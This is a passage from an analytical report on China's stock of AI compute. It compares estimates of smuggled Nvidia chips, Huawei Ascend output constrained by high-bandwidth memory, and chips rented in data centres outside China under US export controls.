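ChinaTalk's smuggling total is 452,000 H100e, about a third lower than Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk modelled only 2025 and took its 2024 figure from CNAS. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions, with 90% intervals in brackets.

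| Period and source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years, ChinaTalk with CNAS for 2024 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
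| Both years, Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100e, so much of the disagreement is about which chip models were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips in 2025 were B200s or B300s, each equivalent to 2.5 H100e, while ChinaTalk assumes fewer. The Financial Times described the B200 as widely available on the Chinese market, which supports the higher share. ChinaTalk also treated A100s as H100s when converting the 2024 chips, and correcting this lowers its total to 415,000 H100e.

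The mix of chips also explains most of the growth in compute from 2024 to 2025. In Epoch AI's figures, the number of chips rose by two thirds while their total compute tripled.

These estimates change a lot when new evidence appears. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or possibly a few thousand. Its researchers then saw an even chance of more than 12,500 in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort, and their later median for 2024 was eleven times that. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after the Supermicro charges became public. Such a large change from a single case suggests that ChinaTalk's interval for 2025, the narrowest in the table, is too narrow.

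The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases also involve a kind of smuggling that Grunewald and Fist treated as unlikely in the first model. In this scenario, a few large buyers pose as cloud companies and pass on chips. Grunewald and Fist assumed one to ten such buyers, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about 63,000 diverted chips a year. They put a 20% probability on this having happened in 2024 alongside the trade through small vendors, 75% on small vendors alone, and 5% on the whole framework being wrong. Most of the compute in the cases that have since come to light went to two large buyers.

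### Evidence from trade records

Customs statistics can point to smuggling that enforcement has not caught. When goods move between two countries, one records an export and the other an import. A large gap between these records, known as mirror data, can be a sign of false declarations. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

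If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers, it would represent between 140,000 and 180,000 H100e, about a quarter of Epoch AI's total. This range is based on Epoch AI's figures of about $17,700 per H100e for the Supermicro servers at the manufacturer's price, and about $22,700 for the chips in the Financial Times report on the Chinese market. However, the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

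Different recording rules can also create a gap between two countries' trade figures without any smuggling. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records imports by the country where a product was made, whereas Taiwan records exports by the country it ships to. A Taiwanese server that travels to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's statistics and an import from Taiwan in China's. Partly for this reason, the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

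The rule can distort the gap for Malaysia in either direction. Malaysia is a major producer of AI servers, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025). If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Singapore who sends it on to China, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Singapore, so the gap grows even if everyone filled in the forms correctly. But a smuggled server made in Taiwan should not appear in the $3.8 billion, even if it passed through Malaysia.

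Large gaps are also common in ordinary trade. The New York Fed has found a growing discrepancy between US and Chinese records of Chinese exports to the United States, partly because importers underreport what they bring in. That discrepancy grew by $25 billion in one year, nearly eight times the Malaysian gap.

Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers China imported from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, a level first reached in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so AI servers must make up much of the value. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the two prices above, that would be 480,000 to 620,000 H100e, at least as much as Epoch AI estimates for all of 2025. About $1 billion of the trade could be the H200s that entered the mainland under licence.

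Their other figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, implies a larger total. The Supermicro case gives a rough way to convert power into chips. If its 80,000 chips needed 100 megawatts, each chip took 1.25 kilowatts, or about 0.71 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts could run 1.2 million chips, equivalent to 2.1 million H100e. But Grunewald says the chips needed over 100 megawatts, which lowers the total. If they needed 150 megawatts, it would be 1.4 million H100e. If the 1.5 gigawatts counts only the power the chips themselves draw, the total could instead be about twice as high.

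Nanos and colleagues' estimate differs from Epoch AI's 660,000 partly because they were writing in December 2026. Adding the compute implied by their $11 billion to Epoch AI's median gives 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e, which is close to the 150-megawatt version but well short of 2.1 million. They believe the largest source is re-exports from the United States, which would not appear in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures. Only the firm's clients can see the detailed evidence, so the 1.5-gigawatt figure is a reason to take the upper half of Epoch AI's interval seriously, but not to replace its estimate.

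Searches for individual transactions find much less. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, or less than 800 H100e at the prices above. Chinese government records also showed universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in the six months to January 2026. Kondi counted only chips that a document named explicitly, and expects the true volume to be much greater. The study is good evidence that the trade continues and of who some of the buyers are, but not of the trade's size.

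Seizures are similarly small. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October they intercepted another shipment, worth US$12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). About 700 seizures of that size would equal the compute that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025. Investigations after the fact tend to turn up more. In November prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 servers (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 7,300 chips, which would make it one of the larger cases on Epoch AI's list.

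### The Megaspeed dispute

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. Its main business was renting them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal. This report counts chips that stayed there as rented capacity, so treating all of Megaspeed's purchases as smuggled would count them twice. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips. The roughly 50,000 it did not find are the ones in Epoch AI's list.

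According to Grunewald, Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many were there. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to conduct what it calls a comprehensive census of its chips.

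The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, and US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026)). Megaspeed reportedly imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026)). Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December that Nvidia had halted shipments because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let inspectors open some boxes. He said he had not believed the company was diverting chips to China. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up in Shanghai (Prokerala's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026)).

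Two people who know a Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which brought about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald, who relays the allegation, notes that some of these may be chips that Megaspeed bought. If the claim is true and the overlap with Megaspeed's purchases is small, these shipments exceed the combined 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's twelve cases.

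The location of the 50,000 chips has a large effect on the national estimate. The rough calculation above assumed that half of them were in China and that the detection rate was 25%, which gave a total of 612,000 H100e. The total would be about 434,000 if none of them went to China and about 790,000 if all of them did. The chips equal only 111,000 H100e, but dividing by the detection rate multiplies every confirmed chip by four. Epoch AI made its estimate before Nvidia said that it had identified substantially all of the chips. If the law firm's census confirms that they are in Southeast Asia, the diversion estimate should fall by more than 111,000 H100e.

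## Chips made in China

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips but does not publish how many it produces. Analysts estimate its output from the supply of parts, then compare that estimate with the company's plans and revenue.

### Why memory sets the limit

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. One or more processor dies do the arithmetic. A factory prints many identical dies on a wafer, cuts them apart and throws away the faulty ones. The share that work is the yield. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits next to the processor dies. Packaging joins these parts through thousands of very fine wires, and a mistake at that stage can waste both working processor dies and working memory.

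Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. Spare dies are useless without memory to go with them, so the scarcer part determines the output:

chips = the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8), × packaging yield

Grunewald used this reasoning in 2026 to model production of the 910C. The supply of dies comes from a second formula:

good dies a year = wafers a month × 12 × Huawei's share × dies per wafer × yield

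His result for 2026 is about 9.4 million dies, enough for 4.7 million chips before packaging losses. Moderate assumptions give a similar number. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, conservatively forecasts that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies the size of the 910C's. If Huawei gets a third of the wafers and half of the dies work, the year's total is 60,000 × 12 × ⅓ × 80 × 0.5, or 9.6 million working dies.

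Memory is far scarcer. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. In Grunewald's model, which assumes eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 70%, 2 million stacks are enough for 175,000 chips, and 7 million are enough for about 600,000. The smaller supply would use only 5% of the 9.4 million dies, and the larger one 19%.

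Patel and colleagues found a similar gap. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with CXMT's memory alone. The 250,000 figure assumes no packaging losses, and making 300,000 would take 2.4 million HBM stacks.

Because dies are so plentiful, the die estimate could be much too high without changing the conclusion. Yield is its weakest input. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one:

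yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone-chip dies work, but at the same defect rate only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. By the same calculation, 18% of the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 mm², would work. That would reduce the 9.6 million dies to 3.4 million. Halving SMIC's capacity as well would leave 1.7 million, which is still about as many as 7 million HBM stacks could supply.

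Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. At the same defect rate, a wafer would produce about 50 good dies of that size, compared with 14 for the 910C. A 950 is worth only half an H100e, versus 0.77 for a 910C, but each wafer would still produce more than twice as much compute. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire also suggests the drop in performance could mean Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful AI chips in quantity.

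### Dies from Taiwan, memory from South Korea

Most of the Ascend chips in use by the end of 2025 probably contained foreign parts. Huawei bought wafers from TSMC through a shell company, which Epoch AI identifies as Sophgo. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. The dies fit both the 910C and the older 910B, which uses one die.

That was enough to make every Ascend chip in ChinaTalk's count for the end of 2025. The count includes 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which together contain 1.9 million dies. If one chip in five failed in packaging, Huawei would have used about 2.4 million dies to make them.

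Sources disagree on how many of those dies came from TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* attributes the 910C's dies to SMIC, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI found dies from TSMC. McGuire says SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in either chip. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, expected SMIC to make enough dies for a million 910Cs in 2025, though Huawei would not have enough memory to use them all. Past Ascend sales are therefore weak evidence of how many chips China can make without foreign suppliers.

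The teardown also found HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The US government announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them between those two dates. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million, which would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if none failed in packaging.

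Epoch AI estimates how much of this stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that each stack holds 16 gigabytes, that Huawei got 80% of them and that 80% of chips survive packaging. The calculation goes as follows:

- Huawei's stockpile: 13 million × 16 × 0.8 = 166 million gigabytes
- Used in 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs: (300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million gigabytes
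- Remaining: about 45 million gigabytes, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs

The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it changes a lot with the assumptions. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks, it would have enough left for 150,000 chips, and if it got 90%, enough for 410,000.

Some HBM also reached China after the controls took effect. Two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached. Patel and colleagues believe this trade stopped after they exposed it in early 2025, but that other smuggling may have continued.

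### Huawei's output in 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, several times the numbers in Grunewald's model. The table divides these chips by the source of their memory. The H100e values use the conversion rates given earlier and add up to about 1% less than the 880,000 that Epoch AI published.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
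|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left from the stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese firm XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

The number of 910Cs is higher than the 280,000 calculated above because Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips.

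The two estimates imply similar amounts of Chinese HBM. Grunewald's 175,000 chips would contain 22.4 million gigabytes, at 128 gigabytes each. The 240,000 950DTs that use Chinese HBM would contain 23.0 million gigabytes, assuming the 96-gigabyte version. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from the chips in the other three rows of the table, which use memory from outside China's HBM industry.

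Half of Huawei's chips avoid the HBM shortage. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory that CXMT already made in large quantities. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own form of HBM, but a purported picture of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the processor dies to be HBM. This memory has half the bandwidth of the 910C's, so Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, which depends less on bandwidth.

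In 2025 Patel and colleagues dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models and predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Their analysis of the HBM shortage may well have been right, but Huawei redesigned its chip to use the memory it could get. A bottleneck model can underestimate production if it leaves out parts that a manufacturer is willing to use.

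Even at 880,000 H100e, Huawei would produce less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and they are about seven times as fast on average.

Some of the numbers in the table may be too high. The figure for the 950PR is Huawei's production target, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) also reports. The same article cites JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that speed, a wafer started after April would not be a finished chip by the end of the year. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei has admitted supply cannot keep up with demand.

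Huawei's specifications also list slower versions of the 950PR, with peak speeds of 919 and 804 trillion 8-bit operations per second rather than 1,000 trillion. If Huawei sells only those versions, the 750,000 chips amount to 305,000 to 350,000 H100e, and the year's total falls by 3% to 8%.

The estimate for the 950DT looks more doubtful because Chinese HBM arrived late. In the autumn, CXMT was still preparing to produce HBM3E, an advanced type. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites a Reuters report from late October that the company planned to begin within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes small-scale production. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that in late November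 no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

If CXMT and XMC supplied no HBM for the 950DT in 2026, Huawei's output would fall to about 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100e. Smuggled memory could fill part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled supply from unusual increases in the two distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The memory in 80,000 950DTs would cost only about $115 million at that price, so a few large undetected shipments could double the smuggled supply.

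Huawei's earlier plans partly match Epoch AI's estimate of 750,000 910Cs and 950DTs. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reports that the company planned to use about 1.6 million dies in 2026 in two types of chip. It aimed to make 100,000 units of a new four-die design, apparently the 950DT. The other chip was the two-die 910C, for which RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* gives a target of 600,000. These targets total 700,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's estimate, and would use 1.6 million dies (600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4), consistent with the reported plan. But the plan had far fewer 950DTs, and given CXMT's difficulties, 100,000 seems more likely than Epoch AI's 320,000.

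Revenue is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026. Across 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI considers reasonable for a 950DT. Average revenue per chip should be below $20,000, because the 950PR has cheaper memory and Huawei keeps some chips for its own cloud business, but $8,000 is low enough to suggest that 1.5 million is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

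### The stock at the end of 2025

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips total 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's chips account for 701,000 of the total.

| Maker | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
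| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 115,000 | 21,700 | 0.19 |
| Total | 2.4 million | 904,000 | 0.37 |

The other manufacturers have sold nearly as many chips as Huawei, but theirs are much slower and together supply less than a quarter of the compute. Their total is probably a little low, because the counts for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame stop around the middle of 2025 and ChinaTalk leaves out several small companies whose chips have no public specifications. Two of those companies have shipped at least 10,000 chips each, which would add only a few thousand H100e at typical speeds.

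Huawei's production in 2025 is a much larger source of uncertainty. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate 805,000 Ascend chips, including 653,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. McGuire cites lower figures: 200,000 AI chips for all of China, from the US Commerce Department, and 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. McGuire also attributes a 2025 estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 to SemiAnalysis, which conflicts with the firm's own 805,000. That range resembles SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 with only Chinese HBM, so the years may have been mixed up.

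The Commerce Department's number may include only Huawei's sales to outside customers. Gulf News reports that Huawei told customers in 2025 that it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, and that it reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business. But even the total of about 300,000 is less than half of what Patel and colleagues estimate.

Huawei's revenue makes the lowest figure, 200,000 chips, hard to believe. The company earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be $37,500 per chip, nearly the price of an Nvidia B300, which is more than three times as fast as a 910C. With 400,000 chips the average would be about $19,000, and with 805,000 about $9,300. Neither price is unreasonable, so revenue alone doesn't show which of these two figures is right.

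If Huawei made only 300,000 910Cs in 2025, and the rest of the count is correct, the estimated national stock falls from 904,000 to about 630,000 H100e, which is still within ChinaTalk's interval. The difference would shrink in 2026, however, because Huawei could still use any HBM left over from 2025. An estimate of the stock at the end of 2026 therefore depends more on the size of Huawei's HBM stockpile than on when Huawei used it.

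The 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce in 2026 would nearly double the stock. If Huawei still makes about 80% of China's AI compute, as Epoch AI assumes, other manufacturers would add another 220,000. Production after 2026 will depend heavily on how quickly CXMT improves its yield.

### Rated speed and measured speed

These totals count Chinese chips at their rated speed, but several pieces of evidence suggest the chips are slower in practice. The best known is a finding that the 910C reaches about 60% of an H100's performance in inference. Tom's Hardware and McGuire both attribute this finding to researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer.

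The 60% figure is widely repeated but not well sourced, so it is better treated as a rough report from early users than as a benchmark result. Connatser quotes a post on X in which Yuchen Jin attributed it to developers' experience and said that hand-written code performed better. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* traces it to an article on a WeChat account, and xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* says the DeepSeek reports behind it have since been deleted.

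If the figure is right, the 910C performs worse than its specifications suggest. It has 77% of the H100's arithmetic speed and about 95% of its memory bandwidth, so an equally efficient system should have reached more than 60% of the H100's performance at either stage of inference. Software probably explains much of the shortfall. According to xpu.pub, users of earlier Ascend chips blamed the chips' disappointing performance mainly on software. Huawei has since changed the hardware to help with this, and the 950 supports the programming method that Nvidia's CUDA software relies on.

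Huawei and the Chinese start-up SiliconFlow reported that the CloudMatrix system ran DeepSeek's R1 model faster than systems of H800s or H100s, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei has an obvious interest in that result. The system uses nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable machines.

Training is harder for Chinese chips than inference because a single fault can interrupt the whole run. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI.

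A team led by Huawei has since successfully used at least 1,000 910Cs to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware. Post-training refines a model after pre-training, the much longer stage in which it learns from trillions of tokens (fragments of text). DeepSeek also used Ascends for some of the training of its V4 model, but nobody has said publicly which stage. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) concludes that the available evidence does not show that V4 was pre-trained on Huawei chips.

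The strongest evidence comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. The usual approximation for training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, and Meituan used over 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

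Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than an H800. Cunningham infers that it was the 910B or something similar. Huawei has reported 30% utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves) for one of its own models, trained on about 6,000 Ascends. At that rate, a 910B performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a day, so the run would take 1.2 million chip-days of uninterrupted work. Allowing for failures and restarts, Cunningham estimates 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips.

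Meituan's account is therefore plausible. The company also says that the run finished without going back to an earlier saved version of the model. Chinese chips can evidently complete a long pre-training run, but their efficiency is unknown because Meituan has not published the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate.

Cunningham's model suggests a large gap in training efficiency between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. In the model, Nvidia's GB300, which uses the B300 chip, is about three times as fast as an Ascend 950DT at inference, but eight to ten times as fast as either a 950DT or a 910C at training. Based on their H100e ratings, the GB300 should be only five times as fast as a 950DT and a little over three times as fast as a 910C.

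Number formats explain much of the difference for the 910C. Its H100e value is based on 16-bit speeds, but DeepSeek trains its models at 8 bits. For a lab that trains at 8 bits on an H100 and at 16 bits on a 910C, the 910C has about 38% of the H100's peak speed, half its official 77%. The 950 supports 8-bit training, so it doesn't have this problem.

At Cunningham's ratios, the 650,000 910Cs in the 2025 stock would do as much training as 65,000 to 81,000 GB300s, or 160,000 to 200,000 H100e, compared with 499,000 H100e at their rated speed. The ratios come from a model that relies on Huawei's utilisation figure, and better software could improve them. Even if the true loss were half as large, China's 910Cs would be worth about 150,000 H100e less for training than at their rated speed.

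## Computing capacity rented outside China

A Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips that never enter China. For example, its engineers in Beijing can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, upload their code and data, train the model and download it.

Renting this capacity was generally legal until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, concluded in 2009 that the controls did not cover computing power provided over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips that they could not buy. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, points out that the US government banned sales of Nvidia's Blackwell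 chips to China and capped sales of the H200, but did not limit how many of either a Chinese company could rent.

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equal to 37,500 H100e. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes this deal and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. It also expects much of the new capacity in the region to serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years.

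### A ceiling and a floor

Cloud companies do not publish how much computing capacity they rent to Chinese customers, and none of the four major American providers would tell ChinaTalk when it asked. In May 2026, King instead worked out the most that Chinese companies could be renting and how much they were reportedly renting already.

The ceiling is all AI chips sold from 2022 through 2025, minus those that a Chinese company could not have rented.

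| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips | 16 million |
| Without the capacity that US frontier laboratories use | 11 million |
| After a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers | 9 million |

The laboratories account for the largest deduction. King includes data centres that opened for them as late as May 2026, because engineers need three to six months to test new chips, so a chip sold in December might not be in use until spring. The last step concerns Epoch AI's "Other" category, which covers every Nvidia customer except CoreWeave, Elon Musk's xAI and the largest cloud companies.

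Nine million H100e is a very loose upper bound, because Chinese companies would reach it only by renting every available chip, leaving none for other cloud customers. The lower bound, about 670,000 H100e, is 7% of that and comes from press reports of particular contracts. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound, provided the reports are accurate.

The number might be even lower. Customers often sign for capacity before the provider has installed it, so contracts can cover more chips than are in use. Unreported contracts would raise the number, and there could be many of them. Just 18 deals the size of Tencent's would reach 670,000.

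King says that rented capacity could already be raising China's compute by over 60%. That implies a base of about 1.1 million H100e before rentals, well below the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. With ChinaTalk's count as the base, the lower bound on rented capacity adds 37%.

### What drives ChinaTalk's estimate

ChinaTalk's simulation gives a median of 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its inputs are a range for each known project and a multiplier for undiscovered projects. Some inputs are fairly firm, such as the narrow range for INF Tech, a Chinese company for which ChinaTalk found confirmed chip counts. But it relied on tender documents and press reports for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia.

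The largest single variable is how much of one cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, was running on the date of ChinaTalk's estimate. Oracle operates the cluster for ByteDance. SemiAnalysis reports that ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer and that the companies' biggest joint cluster in Southeast Asia may eventually reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s. That would be 625,000 H100e, about 60% of ChinaTalk's median for all rented compute.

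The multiplier is harder to check. Multiplying King's floor by about 1.5 would give ChinaTalk's median, which implies that reporters have found two thirds of all rented compute. If they had found half, the total would be 1.3 million, and if they had found a quarter, the rate that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling, it would be 2.7 million. Renting was legal, so customers had less reason to hide it than smugglers do, but a rental contract produces no customs record. ChinaTalk considers neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, the least understood part of the market, and has heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking them for access.

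ChinaTalk calls rented compute the most uncertain of its four estimates, yet the top of its range for rented compute is only three times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggling. A wider range, extending well above 1.8 million, would fit ChinaTalk's description better.

Another way to estimate the rented share is to subtract the compute inside China from the total its AI industry needs. ChinaTalk suggests this in a companion article that puts the total need at about 2.8 million H100e. Subtracting the 1.8 million inside China leaves about one million, in line with the simulation. By the article's own account, this method is less precise than counting chips, and subtraction magnifies any percentage error in the total. If the total were 20% too high or too low, the rented share could be from about 400,000 to 1.5 million.

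### Whether distance rules out training

ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies probably cannot use the rented pool for large-scale training because of latency (the time a message takes to travel across a network). If so, rented chips would matter for running models but hardly at all for training them. A reader commented that the distance between China and a foreign data centre should not prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle.

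Engineers in Beijing can use chips in Johor despite the network delay. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message from Beijing to Johor and back, roughly 9,000 kilometres, takes at least 45 milliseconds. That would be a serious delay between chips working on the same calculation, which exchange results constantly, but those chips are in the same building. The engineers only start the run, watch its progress and occasionally change a setting, and a delay of a twentieth of a second doesn't hinder any of these tasks.

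The volume of data is manageable too. Meituan's training text, at 35 trillion tokens and roughly four bytes per token, would fill 140 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry it in about 31 hours:

140 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second ≈ 112,000 seconds

A finished model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 21 minutes to transfer back to China. Such delays are short compared with a training run that lasts weeks.

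Alibaba's and ByteDance's use of Southeast Asian data centres for training also contradicts ChinaTalk's claim. Latency does matter if a developer combines chips in Johor, Japan and Europe in one run, because the sites would have to exchange results over long distances. This limits how much of the rented pool can work together, but a single large cluster can train a model wherever its users are.

Data rules may be a constraint, but mainly on some kinds of training. Pre-training uses mostly public text, which is already available outside China. A company that wanted to refine a model on its Chinese users' conversations would find it harder to move the data abroad.

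Rented chips may be the best that Chinese developers have for training. ChinaTalk notes that the Southeast Asian projects contain leading-edge chips, much faster than the ones China bought legally or made itself. Their owners can also get repairs from Nvidia, unlike the owners of smuggled chips.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which is a type of regulation that takes effect before public comment. It has been in force since 19 November and contains two separate licence requirements for AI chips, one based on the data centre's customers and one on its location.

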